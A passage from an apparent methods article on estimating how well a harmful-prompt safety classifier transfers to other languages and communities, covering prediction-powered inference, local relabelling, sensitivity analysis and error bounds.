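A general-purpose language model can label every prompt in the log, but its mistakes would bias the result. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to remove that bias. In the version that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, the formula is

estimate = human average + λ × (automatic average on the large set − automatic average on the small set),

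where the small set is the one that people have labelled and λ is a number chosen to reduce the variance. Suppose people find that 1.0% of 2,000 prompts are harmful. The language model marks 1.5% of the same prompts, and 1.7% of another 100,000. With λ = 1, the estimated base rate is 1.0 + (1.7 − 1.5) = 1.2%. The model's tendency to mark too many prompts affects both automatic averages and cancels out. To estimate the TPR, the operator can apply the formula to the share of prompts that are harmful and flagged, apply it again to the share that are harmful, and divide the first result by the second.

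How much this helps depends on how well the model agrees with people. *IndicSafe* has data of roughly the right form, with human labels for a 5% sample of about 60,000 chatbot replies and GPT-4o's labels for all of them. If a model choosing between two labels matched GPT-4o's kappa of 0.64 and marked the same share of items as harmful as people did, the correlation between its labels and theirs would also be 0.64. Each human label would then give as much precision as about 1.7 labels without the method. This is a useful gain, but 30 harmful prompts would still give an imprecise TPR.

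The human-labelled items also have to come from the target language. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did not use a separate set of 288 human-checked items for its correction, because that would have meant assuming, without support, that the automatic labeller makes the same mistakes on both sets. Human labels on English prompts therefore can't correct a model's labels on Hausa prompts unless the model makes the same errors in both languages, and whether it does is the original problem.

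### Local labels on shared items

All the labels so far measure the classifier against whichever standard the annotators apply. If the two communities disagree about what is harmful, the operator also needs crossed annotation. In the earlier example, local labels on the same 1,000 prompts would show that the TPR is 0.62 by the local standard, instead of 0.90. The operator doesn't have to search for rare harmful texts, because the benchmark already contains plenty of them.

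Local labels work particularly well with inverse-odds weighting. Weighting assumes that the same kind of item is harmful equally often in both populations, and new labels can make this true where it was false under the old ones. An operator moving from American to Nigerian English could have Nigerians relabel the random sample of American prompts, then weight it to match the mix of Nigerian prompts. The result would still miss expressions and topics that occur only in Nigeria. A transfer from English to Hausa would also depend on translations, which affect the wording.

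A small set of shared items can show whether a language model is fit to label the rest. Chua and colleagues had a panel of six people label 50 texts. They left out one person at a time and compared that person's labels, and those of six candidate models, with the labels from the rest of the panel. They selected models that agreed with the panel about as well as a person did. However, 50 texts are too few to reliably detect a disagreement on a narrow subject. If the community had a different view of 5% of the texts, a random sample of 50 would include two or three of them on average, with an 8% chance of including none.

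### Ranges when the target has no labels

Without any labels from the target, an operator can ask how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the decision. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with an exponential tilt. For items with the same features, they multiply the odds of the outcome by a constant:

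odds of harm in the target = e^η × odds of harm in the source.

If η is zero, the first transport condition holds. The data can't determine η, so the operator calculates the result for a range of values. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing the range by asking which base rates are plausible in the target.

Take the earlier 1,000 prompts, where 90 of 135 flagged prompts and 10 of 865 unflagged ones are harmful by the source's standard. Suppose that the target has the same mix of prompts, and use the classifier's verdict as the only feature. Doubling the odds of harm raises the expected number of harmful prompts to 108 among the flagged ones and 20 among the others, so the TPR is 108/128:

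| e^η | Base rate | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 0.93 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 12.8% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 17.1% | 0.72 |

If local experts are confident that the base rate is below 13%, and the operator can accept a TPR of 0.85, the disagreement may not matter. But the tilt changes the odds by the same factor for flagged and unflagged prompts. At a base rate of 15%, it gives a TPR of 0.78. The community that added 50 harmful prompts to the source's 100 had the same base rate, but its TPR was 0.62 because the classifier doesn't recognize most of the added prompts. An operator who suspects a specific taboo should use a larger η for prompts about it. Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the method to patients with heart disease.

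The tilt still requires unlabelled target prompts or an assumption about their mix. Without target data, the operator can sometimes calculate a worst case. If the classifier catches 98% of blunt harmful prompts and 82% of disguised ones, and the communities differ only in how common each kind is, its true positive rate in the target community is between 82% and 98%. A second classifier that catches a smaller share of each kind will rank lower whatever the mix.

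Jalaldoust and colleagues generalize this reasoning to any selection diagram. They represent each unknown mechanism by the rules it could follow. For example, a yes/no label that depends on one yes/no feature has only four possible rules: always yes, always no, the same as the feature, or its opposite. Their algorithm searches for the rule probabilities that produce the largest error in the target while still reproducing the source data and keeping every shared mechanism the same. When there are too many rules to list, they use neural networks instead.

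How informative the bound is depends on the diagram. If an S node points to the wording and nothing restricts how the wording may change, the harmful prompts in the target could all be phrased in ways that the classifier misses, so the lower bound on TPR is zero. An honestly drawn diagram for English and Hausa will often lead to this result. Jalaldoust and colleagues explain the method with small artificial systems, in which they know every mechanism.

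### From data to permitted claims

Direct labelling is the only method with evidence from multilingual safety classifiers. Tonneau and colleagues labelled random tweets in eight languages, and Chua and colleagues used local labels to build their Singaporean benchmark. The evidence for the other methods comes from medicine, simulations or other kinds of classifiers, as the last column shows.

| Data held | Level | Ranking | Gap | Threshold | Evidence from |
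|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None from the target | A range, if only the mix differs | If one classifier is better on every kind of item | No | No | Artificial systems |
| Unlabelled prompts, with overlap | TPR and FPR, if only the mix differs | On the same condition | On the same condition | On the same condition | Simulated data |
| Unlabelled prompts and a plausible range of base rates | A range, if the tilt is realistic | If the order holds across the range | A range | If acceptable across the range | Heart disease |
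| Counts of flags | Precision, if TPR and FPR carry over | No new evidence | In precision only | No | HIV testing, images, artificial data |
| Scores on mostly harmless traffic | FPR | No | In FPR only | Controls FPR, leaves TPR unknown | Watermark detectors in eleven languages |
| 10,000 random prompts with labels | FPR closely, TPR roughly | Large differences | Very large differences | Controls FPR, shows TPR roughly | Hate speech classifiers in eight languages |
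| Labels chosen by score, or combined with automatic labels | TPR more precisely | Smaller differences | Smaller differences | Shows both error rates | Simulations, language models as judges |
| Local labels on shared items | By the local standard, for those texts | For those texts | Between standards, for those texts | For those texts | English hate speech, Singaporean safety data |
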